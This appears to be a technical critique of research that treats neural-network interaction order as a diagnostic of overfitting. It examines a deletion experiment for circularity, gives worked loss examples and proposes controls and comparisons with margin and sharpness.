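The researchers' method of measuring interactions may also bias the results towards the early layers, because they mask patches of the features those layers output rather than patches of the photograph. Two networks that share copied layers have exactly the same variables if those layers stay fixed during training, but networks with different early layers have different variables. Their average orders could therefore differ even if they treated the photograph in much the same way. Masking the same pixels for both networks would remove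 this problem.

The measurement also has some noise, because the researchers pick ten of 25 patches at random. If two measurements of one network correlated at only 0.6, two networks with the same true orders would also correlate at about 0.6. The good agreement between networks with shared early layers suggests the noise is smaller than this, unless the researchers used the same patches for both.

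If the finding holds, confusing samples are a property of a particular network, not of the dataset. A developer couldn't use them to clean a training set, because a network with different early layers would have different confusing samples. Confusing samples could still help someone decide which of a particular network's answers to check.

### Deleting the interactions that don't transfer

He and colleagues also tried to test whether interactions that don't transfer cause overfitting. For each sample, they took the network's log-odds for the true class and subtracted every salient interaction that the model trained on the test data didn't share. They kept interactions below the salience threshold, then converted the result to a probability and recomputed the loss.

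He and colleagues tested this deletion on nine networks: four image classifiers trained on Tiny-ImageNet, one trained on bird photographs, and four language models trained on film reviews, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The deletion considerably narrowed the gap between training and test loss, mainly by raising the training loss, while the test loss hardly changed. They conclude that the deleted interactions were the fundamental cause of overfitting.

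If deleting some effects lowers the score on training samples but not on test samples, those effects were helping only on the training samples. But the method of deletion could produce much the same result in a network that hasn't overfitted.

The problem is that He and colleagues chose the interactions with a model trained on the test data. This model has learned the correct labels of the test samples, so its interactions on them mostly support the right answer. Interactions in the original network that also support the right answer are therefore likely to have a match, while those that oppose it are likely to be deleted. The test-trained model did not learn from the training samples and makes more mistakes on them, so interactions that support the right answer are more likely to be deleted on those samples.

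Suppose the original network has not overfitted at all. On every training and test sample, its positive effects add up to +6 and its negative effects to −3, for a score of 3. On test samples, 80% of the positive strength and 20% of the negative strength have a match. On training samples, the shares are 60% and 40%.

| | Score before | Score after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
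| Training samples | 3 | 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| Test samples | 3 | 4.8 − 0.6 = 4.2 | 0.049 | 0.015 |

The deletion raises the training loss and lowers the test loss, even though there was no overfitting to remove. In the real experiment the test loss stayed about the same, so this bias can't be the only factor affecting the losses.

Deleting interactions also tends to make a network less confident. Suppose all training samples and 85% of test samples have a score of 6, while the other 15% of test samples have a score of −1.5. Deleting two thirds of all interactions at random would, on average, cut every score to a third.

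| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.002 | 0.127 |
| Test loss | 0.257 | 0.254 |
| Loss gap | 0.255 | 0.127 |

The gap halves, the training loss rises and the test loss barely moves. This is the pattern He and colleagues found, but here the deletion removed interactions regardless of whether they transfer.

A fair control would delete randomly chosen interactions with the same total strength at each order, and repeat this many times. It has to leave the signs to chance, because the loss on a complete input depends only on the sum of the remaining effects, so any deletion with the same positive total and the same negative total gives exactly the same loss. For the same reason, the experiment provides little information about individual interactions. It measures only whether the deleted effects have a positive sum on training samples and a sum near zero on test samples.

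A second control would remove the circularity by using a comparison network trained on a third dataset to choose what to delete, then computing the losses on the original training and test sets. The comparison network would have seen neither set, so it couldn't favour one over the other. If the gap still narrowed more than with random deletion, He and colleagues would have much better evidence.

Neither experiment would test order as such. For that, one could delete every interaction above order three, without using a second network at all.

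Even with good controls, deleting interactions would show which parts of the output make up the gap, but not what causes overfitting during training. A network that could not learn those interactions might fit the same samples in another way. Deletion also can't repair the network, because it requires the correct label of every sample and doesn't lower the test loss.

### What a useful diagnostic would have to show

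Other signs of overfitting take much less computation than interaction order. Computing a network's confidence or margin takes one run per sample. The margin is the difference between the network's score for the true class and its highest score for a wrong class. Sharpness, which measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, takes more computation but no masking. To be worth the extra computation, interaction order has to predict overfitting better than these measures or improve predictions that use them.

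*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), by Jiang and colleagues, is a good model for such a comparison. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures. Dziugaite and colleagues replied in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages over many networks can hide failures, and that a measure should be judged by how consistently it predicts generalization across settings.

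A smaller test with 100 networks would be enough to start with. The networks would differ in design, amount of data, weight decay and random initialization, but training would stop at the same loss for all of them. The experimenter would fix the variables, mask and salience threshold before looking at the results, then compare pairs of networks and count how often the one with the higher average order also has the higher test loss. The rank correlation is twice that fraction minus 1, so 75% of pairs would give 0.5, while 50% would give 0 and make order useless as a predictor.

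This number could be misleading if, for example, one architecture had both high-order interactions and a high test loss for unrelated reasons. It would help to compare only pairs of networks that differ in a single setting, and to choose a cutoff on some architectures, such as VGG and ResNet, and test it on others, such as transformers. Computing the interactions takes about two hours per network, so 100 networks would take less than nine days on one machine.

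It also matters whether the diagnostic predicts the loss gap or accuracy. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* attributes better generalisation to low-order networks and better modelling of structure to high-order ones. In the experiments with context penalties, the networks with the widest loss gaps were often slightly more accurate than normal ones, so even a diagnostic that predicted the loss gap perfectly could lead a developer to reject the more accurate network.

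Error rates matter most when flagging single samples. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images, and a high average order flags 40 of these along with 95 of the 950 images it classifies correctly. The flag catches 80% of the mistakes and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other images, but only 40 of the 135 flagged images, or 30%, are mistakes. The 135 images with the lowest confidence might well include more mistakes, and finding them takes one run of the network per image instead of 1,024.

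No paper that proposes interactions as a diagnostic reports this kind of comparison in its main experiments. The papers mostly follow a few training runs and show that interaction orders rise as the loss gap widens. Zhang, Ren and Lou describe their August 2026 result more cautiously, as a "strong association" between overfitting and the learning of medium- and high-order interactions.

The natural test for language models is to fine-tune the same model on several datasets of different sizes and choose two checkpoints from each run, one by a fixed rule about interactions and the other by the loss on held-out examples. The interaction rule would be worth using if its checkpoints answered new prompts better, or answered them equally well without the need for held-out examples.
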